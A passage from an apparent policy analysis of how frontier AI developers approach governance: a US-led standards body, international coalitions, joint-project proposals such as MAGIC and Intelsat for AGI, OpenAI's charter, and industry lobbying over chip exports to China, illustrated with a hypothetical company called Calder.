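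OpenAI's proposal for federal law, published eight days earlier, was weaker on this point. It would require an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office, before a model's release. But the center could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). In September, Lehane (2026) went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asking for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

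Amodei's international plan grew out of his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which proposed an "entente", a strategy in which "a coalition of democracies seeks to gain a clear advantage" in powerful AI. The coalition would secure its supply chain, build quickly, and deny its adversaries chips and the machines that make them. It would then use its lead to gain military superiority while offering the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries in return for their support.

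By 2026, Amodei had added cooperation on safety to his proposed coalition. Members would have compatible rules on the risks his agency was meant to control. They would also share chips, defend one another and spread AI's economic benefits, and they would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition would not be a world regulator. Amodei wants to make joining steadily more attractive, and staying out steadily less so, until, ideally, the whole world has joined. The coalition would still deny chips to its adversaries.

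### The case for starting with Washington

A large part of the case for a US-led forum is that it could be set up quickly. Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government could cover most of them with one law. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the standards body running within months. He expected dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities to appear in open-source models, beyond any government's control, within 18 months. If he is right, an imperfect American body set up this winter could be more useful than a universal one set up in 2032.

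An inspector from an allied government is also much less likely to steal a model than one from a rival government. Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a universal jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards), and published the result, according to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. OpenAI seems very unlikely to give a Chinese ministry an unreleased model on the same terms.

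Finally, access gives countries a reason to join that most international agreements lack. A country with no frontier developer would get the best models in return for accepting rules that mostly bind foreign companies. Standards are also close to the minimum that governments could agree on. Victor Riparbelli, who runs the British AI company Synthesia and attended the lunch, called them "the most realistic to agree on", according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026).

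### Whether rivals and allies would accept it

The incentive to join is weakest for China, whose membership matters most. The rules would restrict China's own AI developers, and access to Calder's models is less valuable to China because it has Lanting. The forum could sign up dozens of countries that were never going to build frontier AI without including China, the main competitor.

The other reason Hassabis gives for complying is that a frontier model would eventually have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This requirement would persuade a company that wants American customers. ITPro, in *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, doubts that it would be enough to persuade China, which responded to the summer's proposals by calling for a global AI organization open to all countries. The requirement would also have little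 effect on a developer that published its model's weights abroad, because Americans could download them anyway.

Some allies are wary too. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral and was at the lunch, told Politico that American companies could become unassailable abroad "by owning the standards and enforcing them". Nguyen and colleagues expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body judge international standards, and propose reserving seats on it for allied governments.

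Seats on the board might not be enough if the president can overrule it. Gadinis argues that since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House, and that an AI regulator would too. That September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". An ally that built its hospitals or its defenses around American models would have to trust that no future president would cut off its access, which the companies can't promise.

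### Whether the companies would control their own regulator

The companies would supply most of the money and expertise for the body Hassabis proposes, and would help write its first tests. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the firms whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 crisis. A company could benefit from this arrangement without bribing anyone. Calder's engineers, for example, could suggest the tests they know best, and the body might have nobody who could think of better ones.

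The rules could also protect large companies from small ones. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification. Hassabis and OpenAI would both exempt developers below the frontier. But the exemption ends just when a start-up becomes a serious competitor, and Khan compares the audits and evaluations that OpenAI's plan would then require to a tollbooth. The effect depends on where the threshold is and who pays for the tests, which OpenAI's plan does not specify.

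Hassabis's proposals for an independent board majority and secret tests are partial answers. Nguyen and colleagues would go further by dividing the work: only neutral funders would pay for deciding what counts as safe, companies could pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. This seems a better safeguard than a well-chosen board, because even independent board members can come to share the industry's views.

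Gadinis prefers a private body to a government regulator and draws on the history of accounting. In 1973, the profession's own organizations founded a committee in London to write international accounting standards. They ran it until the SEC refused to recognize its standards unless it changed. In 2001, it became a board whose full-time members had to give up their ties to firms, and a group of securities regulators later gained a veto over appointments. This is encouraging for a body that starts under industry control, but the committee reformed because a powerful regulator could refuse to accept its work. The Standards Authority would need someone with similar power over it, and since the executive order stalled, it is unclear who in Washington would have that power.

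### Whether a club would harden the race

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, objected to the entente as soon as Amodei proposed it. In *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), he called it a suicide race, because nobody yet knows how to control AGI and so no country would win by building it first. A coalition that tries to outbuild China and deny it chips gives China a reason to build faster and to suspect that any safety rule the coalition proposes is another attempt to hold it back. China could also build up a rival organization, as the Soviet Union did in response to Intelsat.

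Amodei's best reply is that a coalition with a lead can slow down without immediately losing it. Suppose the club's best models are nine months ahead of Lanting's, and the club halves its pace while Lanting continues at full speed. Lanting would need 18 months to catch up, and the club could use those months for safety research. Export controls that lengthened the lead would also lengthen the possible slowdown. But the lead would eventually run out, sooner if Lanting could copy the club's methods, and Calder and Lanting would then be back in the prisoner's dilemma. The club can provide time to reach an agreement with China but can't replace one, and the export controls that extend that time may make an agreement harder to reach.

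Governments have so far made more progress on the supply-chain part of the coalition than on the standards part. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. The declaration set up five working groups and imposed no immediate trade restrictions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a separate forum in Geneva that July, where all 193 UN members discussed AI.

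Reif, a former president of MIT, would rather the United States talk to China directly about red lines. He thinks Beijing would probably engage, because it wants to look responsible and most likely has its own fears about what AI could do to its society. Direct talks would not rule out an American standards body and might even benefit from one, since negotiators would have tested standards to discuss.

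This is roughly what the companies say they want. Hassabis calls his plan "a strong starting point for creating shared international standards", and Lehane argues that the United States must establish credible standards at home before it can lead abroad. Standards have spread this way before. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and countries that ignore its standards risk being blacklisted. China joined in 2007. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the international accounting standards that began with the London committee, although the United States still uses its own. The international standards spread further than the American ones, and did so after their founders had given up control.

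Such growth can also be slow. China joined the task force 18 years after its founding. The Soviet Union joined the UN's civil aviation organization 26 years after the 1944 conference, hosted by the United States, that led to it. Hassabis thinks AGI is probably "only a few short years away". If he is right, China would have to join far sooner than in these cases to be a member before AGI arrives, or be a founding member, as the Soviet Union was at the IAEA.

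## Support for a single joint project

Calder would keep training its own models under either the US-led forum or Hassabis's standards body. In a joint project, several states would build frontier AI together, and Calder would become a contractor or give up frontier research. Hassabis appears to have come closer to asking for this than the head of any other leading developer. OpenAI promised something related in 2018, when it was still a small nonprofit, but has since said less about it.

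### Hassabis's wish for a CERN

In Davos on January 20, 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if every other big AI company in the world were willing to pause (Stellar Moments, *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age*, 2026). "I think so," he said. He added that he had always hoped that as AGI came close, "all the best minds in the world would collaborate together" on the final steps in a rigorous scientific way, in an international equivalent of CERN. Philosophers, economists and social scientists would help work out what people want from the technology.

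Hassabis did not expect this soon. He said a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) takes the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. Wright remarked that this was a pretty easy thing for Hassabis to say, since nobody expects all the other companies to agree.

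Hassabis had voiced the same doubts the year before. In February 2025, after the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint statement at the Paris AI summit, he said that agreeing on rules seemed "very difficult for the world to do" and pointed to the poor record on climate. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* reported that he had no specific plan for cooperation. ABS-CBN's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'* (2025) reported that he told a London festival audience that June that some form of international cooperation was essential but looked difficult given the geopolitical situation.

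In the Davos answer, Hassabis did not say who would own the results or whether Google would stop its own research while the laboratory operated. He spoke of the "final steps", which suggests that companies would compete until AGI was near and then combine. The project would then have the advantage of starting with every company's best work, but each company would have to join just when its own research was about to become most valuable.

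In August 2026 he wrote to his staff that AGI was close, so by his own account that time has nearly come. But the detailed plan he had published a few weeks earlier was for the American standards body, which could start without China's consent.

Hassabis also probably lacks the authority to commit Google DeepMind to a merger. The August note announced that he was stepping down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs daily operations and reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. Hassabis's new job includes strategy for AGI, so he may still persuade Alphabet. But Pichai, the board and the founders who control the votes would have to agree, and none of them seems to have endorsed the idea.

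### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a more definite commitment. OpenAI's founders worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

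The word "project" in OpenAI's promise could cover a laboratory run by several states as well as a rival company. OpenAI would judge for itself whether the other project was careful enough and really ahead. If Calder and an equally good competitor had both made this promise, and each thought itself slightly ahead, both would go on racing. The promise would work best when one project had a clear lead, which is when the company behind has the least to lose by giving up. It would still have some value then, since a company that is losing may be the most tempted to skip precautions.

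The promise nearly disappeared when OpenAI restructured in 2025, because the original plan did not mention the charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had criticized the plan. One concession required the new for-profit company to adopt the charter as the principles it would use to carry out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions that we got".

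OpenAI would therefore risk legal action if it openly abandoned the charter. Enforcing the promise itself would be much harder. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it isn't. The OpenAI Foundation can require the company to halt the release of a model on safety grounds, but it is less clear that this power includes ordering it to help a competitor.

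The restructuring also ended the nonprofit's special right to govern AGI and extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology to include AGI. Under the old structure, the nonprofit could in principle have decided not to sell AGI at all, or perhaps to hand it to an international body. That power might have been more useful to a joint project than the promise.

In April 2026 OpenAI published five new principles. They do not mention stepping aside for another project, as Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Instead, OpenAI expects the periods of collaboration described earlier, after which it could resume the race. The new principles do not withdraw the old promise to step aside, but in the policy agenda it published that June, OpenAI (2026) named them, rather than the charter, as the guide to its work.

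### What other company leaders want instead

In 2023, OpenAI's founders listed a government project that existing efforts would join as one way for the leading developers to coordinate. Altman has since talked mostly about agreements between companies that remain separate. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Fortune's editor asked him why he did not get into a room with Amodei, Hassabis and Musk to make a safety plan. "I think that will happen," he said, adding that nobody could let egos or profit incentives get in the way. The pact he hinted at would slow development and deal with safety risks collectively, but he did not suggest that the companies would combine their research.

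Altman also has an argument against putting AGI in one place. Desmarais reported that he wrote in April that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution is to share it widely so that "no one" has the ring. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he warned again in September about AI power concentrated in a few entities. In OpenAI's November proposal for limits on superintelligence, Altman and Brockman defended commercial competition partly because it "helps prevent a concentration of power".

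This is a serious objection, and people who favor joint projects largely accept it. Forethought, whose plan for a joint venture appeared above, lists concentration and abuse of power among the main drawbacks of an international project compared with regulated private companies. It proposes dividing control inside the project through voting rules, encrypted weights and kill switches held by several governments. Competition between companies spreads the technology over several owners, but each owner has full control of its own models. If only three or four companies can build superintelligence, few owners will hold that power, and they won't answer to a board of governments. Altman's argument is much stronger against a project that a single government could seize than against one whose members can actually stop each other.

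Amodei wants the US industry to coordinate and hopes for an international pact, but his plans keep development in separate companies. A joint project also faces a personal obstacle, since Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Murgia (2026) writes in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that the schism between the two companies has produced something like a race toward ever more powerful models. They can share a testing standard without trusting each other much, but sharing a laboratory would require more trust.

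No other head of a leading developer appears to have publicly asked governments to pool frontier development. Their silence is weaker evidence of opposition than a refusal would be, because governments have not presented them with a concrete plan.

### What the main designs would do to a company

Researchers outside the leading companies have proposed such plans. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the strictest in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, under which one highly secure facility would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote Forethought's plan, Intelsat for AGI, in which states would own the project and hire companies to develop the AI. Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies, modeled on the program that built the F-35 fighter.

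| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training outside the project | Illegal | Only with the project's approval | Allowed at first, later absorbed |
| Calder's role | None at the frontier | Contractor, if chosen, and possible investor | Partner |
| Calder's say in decisions | None | No votes | Consulted |
| Profit | Shared among member states | At least 77% for states | Shared with companies |
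| China | A possible founder | Invited, but not as a founder | Outside, with agreements possible later |

**MAGIC** would end Calder's frontier business by banning training runs outside the facility above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations, the basic steps of arithmetic that chips perform. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took about 20 times as many, so the ban would cover Calder's next model and even models much weaker than those it already sells. Cloud providers would have to block larger runs, and countries that did not comply would lose access to advanced chips. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images, could continue as before.

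The facility's researchers would start with models at about GPT-4's level, look for safer designs, and stop if they could not show that the next step was safe. They would not try to build the most powerful model quickly. The plan does not address compensation for companies, and it deliberately leaves aside whether governments could agree to it. It also acknowledges that many separate research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and that a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories might work instead. A company might survive as one of those laboratories, but its owners would lose the right to decide what to build.

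One of the three, Andrea Miotti, then worked at Conjecture, a small AI company in London, so the idea came partly from within the industry. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) later explained why he would not rely on the companies' voluntary safety policies. These policies let a company set its own level of acceptable risk and break its own rules if it thinks a less careful competitor is catching up. A training ban that applied to everyone would remove that reason for breaking them.

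**Intelsat for AGI** leaves more room for companies. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15%. Another 10% would be for countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained frontier models without permission or attacked members. Half of that 10% would be divided equally and half according to population. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

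MacAskill's plan lets companies buy shares in the project, partly to make it "more palatable to the private sector". If the project made a profit of $100 billion and Calder had bought 5% of the project, Calder would receive $5 billion, plus whatever it earned as a contractor. All the private investors together could receive at most $23 billion, and the project would own the models.

Companies could not vote their shares, but buying them could still affect who controlled the project. If companies bought the whole 23%, countries would hold the other 77%, and the United States' 52% stake would give it 67.5% of the votes. This is just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions, which include choosing the contractor. In MacAskill's summary, two-thirds of the founding members must also agree, which would protect the allies, but the voting rules in his draft treaty omit this condition. Without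 it, Calder's best way to win the contract might be to gain Washington's support, and the allies would have reason to limit how much equity private investors could buy.

The ban on frontier training outside the project also has a limited exception. Under the draft treaty, a member could allow a training run of more than 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, if the project approved it and inspectors could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. Calder might be able to train a large model for medicine or engineering under this exception, but it would need permission from a project that could be selling competing products.

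MacAskill published the plan as unfinished work and expects many of the details to be wrong. He tentatively prefers an international project because a project with a monopoly on AGI could slow down at dangerous moments, even for a few months at a time, without a competitor overtaking it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a different way to share AGI, in which companies would keep building it and people around the world could own shares in those companies.

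**The allied partnership** is designed to win the companies' support. Belfield expects them to oppose a state-run project because it could exclude them from the frontier. He thinks the US government would want their active and willing help, and would be most likely to get it by letting them profit. The partnership would begin with a pilot, in which governments would order the next generation of chips in advance and the companies would help build a large cluster and train a model on it. Licensed companies in each member country could then adapt the model and sell access to it. Calder could continue to train its own models.

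This would last only through the project's early phase. If the partnership did well, governments could absorb the remaining private projects into it, and chipmakers could give it first access to their most advanced chips, or eventually sell them to no one else. Calder could stay out, but it would fall behind without new chips. Even the design most favorable to companies could end with no independent frontier developers. If Calder were farsighted, it would negotiate the terms of this later phase before agreeing to the early one.

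Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. Private development comes first only on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments rather than measurements.

### Rival states and willing researchers

Hassabis said that the whole world would have to agree, and of the three plans, only MAGIC comes close to that. The MAGIC plan suggests that the United States and China could champion the project together, perhaps with the facility in a neutral country such as Singapore. MacAskill would invite China to join, and would exclude Taiwan from the founders to make that easier, but he assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder. Belfield thinks that a joint American and Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has so many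 military uses and the risk of theft is so high. Companies keep the most under the plan that leaves China out and lose their frontier business under the one where China could be a founder, so a chief executive may have to choose between a worldwide project and a healthy company.

CERN avoids much of this problem because it publishes its results, but a joint AI project would have to keep its weights secret. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments, cut off from the internet. They would face prison for leaks and could not do similar work after they left. The plan cites the secrecy of the Manhattan Project as evidence that this can work. Belfield expects strict security to include windowless workrooms, intrusive background checks and limits on foreign travel, and he expects it to hurt recruitment. The laboratory that Hassabis describes, with philosophers and the best minds from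 everywhere, would be hard to run under such rules.

Secrecy matters to the companies because they cannot transfer their researchers to the project against their will. Calder's board could transfer the company's model weights and rent out its chips, but its engineers could resign rather than move to a guarded compound. Some would fail a security check because of their nationality. If the project banned frontier work everywhere else, the engineers would have fewer alternatives, but scientists with no other choice may not do very good work. MacAskill thinks that an international project would attract more of the best people than an American government project. The international project would still have to compete with what they can earn from company shares now.

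### From praise to an offer

Hassabis's remarks do not establish that Google would merge DeepMind into a world laboratory if governments built one. Companies can express support for a joint project with different levels of commitment. The chief executive of Calder, a hypothetical AI company, could say in an interview that she would love to see a CERN for AI. She could have the board promise that Calder will stop competing if a careful project takes the lead. Or she could write to several governments and offer 300 researchers, a copy of Calder's model weights and a fifth of its chips, to be delivered within six months of the project's founding.

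Hassabis's wish for a CERN for AI, as expressed in the interview, is an ideal that does not oblige him or Google to do anything, though he has repeated his support for international cooperation and may well mean it. His answer about the pause is slightly stronger, since he said he would advocate one if everybody else were willing. OpenAI's charter contains a conditional promise that specifies a trigger and what the company would do, though OpenAI would judge whether the trigger had been met.

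A promise costs little if its condition is very unlikely to be met. If Calder's independence is worth $1 trillion to its owners and there is a 1% chance that every rival will join, promising to merge in that case has an expected cost of $10 billion. That is a lot of money, but much less than the promise appears to cost when the chief executive announces it. She could also hope to renegotiate if every rival did join.

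Still, a leader can set a condition in good faith. A company that merged its research into a joint project while its competitors kept racing might only help them win, and the same reasoning supports slowing down only when others do. The better test of a leader's commitment is whether they work to bring the condition about. Hassabis has, at least in public, put much more effort into the standards body than into a joint laboratory.

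No frontier company appears to have publicly offered staff, weights or computing power to a joint project of states. Companies have shared things that are easier to take back. Anthropic gives outside evaluators the same access as an employee, but it keeps the models. In September 2026, Google opened the DeepMind Institute, a forum for its own and outside researchers to tackle the biggest questions about AGI, according to *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026). The institute has some of the broad conversation that Hassabis wants from a CERN-like project, but a company set it up and no government has to share control of it.

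Alphabet has also agreed to supply cloud computing to Discovery Loop, an independent company that aims to automate research in machine learning and other sciences. Jeff Dean left his post as Google's chief scientist in August to co-found it, and Alphabet became a founding investor, Nolan reported. Dean said that working outside a public company let the team make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. Alphabet can evidently support research it does not run when it gets a stake in return. A joint project that offered equity could appeal to companies for the same reason, although a 5% share without votes would be poor compensation for closing Google DeepMind's frontier work.

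A company that really wanted a joint project could propose one without waiting for worldwide agreement. Calder could publish an offer that took effect only if two named competitors and five governments signed the same terms by a certain date. It would have to hand over its researchers' work only if they accepted, and would otherwise lose just some negotiating room. Before any handover, its lawyers would need governments to settle the competition-law problem. The offer would show which assets Calder was willing to give up and on what terms, and it would give governments a specific proposal to accept or refuse.

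## The case for national champions in a race with China

The companies that have asked for limits on AI have also asked Washington to help them beat China. They act as national champions, companies that present their own success as their country's and ask for state support on that basis. They made this case most fully in March 2025, when the White House invited advice on an AI Action Plan. President Trump had ordered the plan that January as part of a policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI.

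### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the claim that frontier AI will determine which countries are powerful. Anthropic (2025) told the White House that AI could match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or 2027, and that the government should treat it as "a critical national asset". In *Winning the AI race*, his Senate testimony of May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the United States overtook Britain in the 1800s by using electricity and machine tools more broadly than any other country. Anthropic focused on who builds the best AI and Smith more on who uses it most widely, which can lead to different policies.

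Companies also claim that China will not stop. OpenAI's submission, signed by Lehane (2025), described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and able to marshal data, energy, talent and money quickly. In *Inside the AI race*, a sponsored Axios interview, Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, called the competition "a real race" and said China would invest a trillion dollars by 2030.

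If so, a rule that binds only American companies reduces their lead. A California safety law would bind Calder but would be much harder to enforce against Lanting. Lehane applied the same reasoning to copyright, arguing that Chinese developers would train on whatever they liked and that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

The conclusion is that the state should clear the way for its own companies, with fewer rules, more electricity and help in selling abroad.

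This is a good argument against rules that bind Calder alone, but not against an agreement that also binds Lanting. To oppose such an agreement, a company would also have to argue that China would refuse to sign or would cheat without getting caught. That may be true, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not make that case in their submissions.

### What five companies asked for in 2025

The companies all wanted changes to the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and capped how many advanced American chips most of them could import. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compares several of the submissions, and PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* summarizes Meta's and Microsoft's. In the table, "fair use" refers to the American legal doctrine that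 allows some copying without the owner's permission.

| | Chips and China | State AI laws | Energy | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keep chips from China; lift caps for countries that commit to "democratic AI" | Override them for companies in a voluntary federal scheme | New transmission lines, faster permits, public finance | Training is fair use |
| Anthropic | Tighten controls, including on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China | No request | 50 more gigawatts for AI by 2027 | Fair use, through a coalition |
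| Google | "Balanced" controls that burden American cloud providers less | Override those on frontier models | Faster permits, new transmission lines | Fair use and exceptions for data mining |
| Meta | No export controls on open-weight models | Warned that differing state rules would raise costs | Not a main request | An executive order declaring training fair use |
| Microsoft | Keep security standards; drop caps for partner countries | Not a main request | A modern grid, faster permits | Fair use, through a coalition |

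The companies broadly agreed about energy and copyright, where the same policy would help all of them, but disagreed about chips, where their business interests differed. Microsoft was building AI infrastructure in more than 40 countries and would lose customers under the caps. Meta gave away its models' weights and wanted to keep doing so. Anthropic had little to lose from tighter controls, and as a large buyer of scarce chips it might gain if foreign buyers got fewer. The companies may all have believed what they wrote, but the policies they presented as in the national interest seldom did much harm to their own businesses.

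Some of the requests would make an international inspectorate harder to build. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) said governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models". Google also wanted each developer's home government to do the testing and other countries to accept the results. Lehane wanted Washington to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their laws on American AI firms.

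AI Progress (2025), a copyright coalition whose members included all five companies, went further and asked the US government to prohibit efforts by governments to compel access to source code, algorithms and datasets. An inspector checking Calder's training run would need to see at least some of these. The coalition was writing about copyright and may not have had safety inspectors in mind, but it made no exception for them. Two years earlier, OpenAI's founders had asked for an international agency with the power to inspect their systems.

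The final plan, published in July 2025, gave the companies much of what they wanted. It did not explicitly override state laws but proposed packages of American models, infrastructure and standards for allies, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *The White House's AI Action Plan*. Anthropic welcomed the faster permits for data centers and again asked for strict export controls in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*.

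### How the positions changed by 2026

OpenAI's position changed the most. In 2025 it wanted a "purely voluntary" partnership with the federal government, with protection from state frontier safety laws in return for taking part. By September 2026, Lehane wanted mandatory national safety requirements and supported state laws until Congress acted. He hoped the states would converge on common rules that Congress could then adopt, which he called "reverse federalism". OpenAI now supported some bills it had declined to endorse before, and Lehane said a recent jump in capabilities had led it to reconsider.

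Lehane still based his argument on the race with China. He wrote that the United States "cannot win the AI era on capability alone" because people and governments will not adopt technology they do not trust. Within 18 months, OpenAI had cited American leadership as a reason to escape state rules and later as a reason to strengthen them.

Google's position also seems to have changed, judging by Hassabis's plan for a standards body. In 2025 Google wanted evaluations to be voluntary, but Hassabis would eventually make them compulsory. An American body would still test Google's models, as Google had asked. Google had also wanted other countries to accept the American results without repeating the tests. Hassabis would require foreign models to pass the American tests too.

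Anthropic has asked for a way to slow down together and has also hardened its position on China. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), Amodei called in July 2026 for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of another developer's model. Microsoft stayed closer to its earlier position. It organized a letter that month defending open-weight models as part of American leadership, and OpenAI later signed. Meta does not appear to have withdrawn its case for racing, although its chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

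If frontier AI decides national power, a government has reason to control its national champions as well as help them. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person could use its newest models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts. In 2025, Anthropic had itself recommended export restrictions on "certain model weights". The order went well beyond that recommendation, but it followed from the same premise about national power.

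### Whether to sell chips to China

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, and Anthropic both say they want the United States to win, but they disagree about whether to sell chips to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told House committees on December 1, 2026 that keeping American suppliers out of China would give Huawei a protected home market to grow in. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said, referring to the mobile networks of which Huawei became a leading supplier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in July that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China". EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports both positions.

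Huang thinks the United States leads if the world builds on American chips. He also had a large commercial reason to hold this view, since in 2025 he valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. Amodei thinks the United States leads if Americans have the best models, and that selling chips to China helps it catch up. Anthropic explained in its 2025 submission that even a weaker chip like Nvidia's H20 matters. The H20 was worse than Nvidia's best chips for initial training but very good at generating text, and developers need to generate a lot of text when they train models by rewarding good answers.

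Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022 but has since allowed some sales. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In the quarter that ended in July 2026, H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue, partly because Chinese restrictions kept Nvidia from selling all the chips that Washington had licensed.

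In November 2026 Huang resigned over a personal scandal that drew Congress's attention to Nvidia's dealings with China. While he was gone, the company stopped selling AI chips to China although it still had US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The board reinstated him after 11 days. Nvidia then announced that smaller cloud companies would have to verify who was using its chips and where (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026).

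The evidence does not clearly favor either man. Beijing limited purchases that Washington had allowed, which weakens Huang's case because it suggests that China wants its own chip industry whether or not Nvidia will sell. But controls have not stopped Chinese developers. They raised costs and uncertainty, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), but developers adapted by using permitted chips, designing models that needed less computing power and improving their software. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) expect that further US pressure will speed up the move to domestic chips. Global Times is a state newspaper and has reason to publish predictions that the controls will fail, though Huang makes nearly the same prediction.

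The choice would affect how governments could enforce an agreement. Amodei's policy may buy time to negotiate, while Huang's would leave Chinese developers relying on American chips, which Washington could then threaten to withhold. A possible compromise is to sell chips in batches, releasing each batch only after inspectors confirm that Lanting has kept to the agreed limits. The batches would have to be small, because Washington could not take back chips already sold. China would also have to want the chips enough to admit the inspectors, and its recent restrictions make that doubtful.

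### OpenAI's partnerships with foreign governments

OpenAI has also tried to recruit other countries to its side of the race. Lehane defined the market for American AI as "the entire world less the PRC and its few allies" and proposed a compact among partner nations to finance data centers and agree on security standards. He warned that if the United States moved slowly, investors' money would go to projects shaped by China.

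Two months later, in May 2025, the company launched OpenAI for Countries, offering to help governments build data centers at home and to provide versions of ChatGPT adapted to their languages and public services. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, including its sites in the United States. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and other companies announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI announced projects in Norway and Britain later that year.

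Lehane wanted countries that used AI to "promote more freedoms for their citizens" to have the easiest access to chips. OpenAI seems to have applied this condition loosely to the Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. Anthropic had warned in its submission that authoritarian governments were courting American companies with cheap energy, and that keeping model weights in such countries could expose them to theft or coercion.

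These partnerships spread the use of frontier AI without sharing much control over it. If Calder built a data center in a partner country on similar terms, the country would get computing power, jobs and perhaps a return on its investment. Calder would still decide on the training run, keep the weights and employ the researchers. The host would have some bargaining power, because it could cut off the electricity or seize the building, but no vote on how Calder developed the next model.

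The partnerships could also make a joint project harder to start. A government that has put billions into OpenAI's data centers has a stake in the company's success and may see less need for a laboratory of its own. Smith told the Senate that whoever spreads its technology fastest will probably win, because a country that standardizes on one AI platform is likely to keep relying on it. If he is right, many potential members of a joint project could soon be committed to one company's products.

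### How far behind China is

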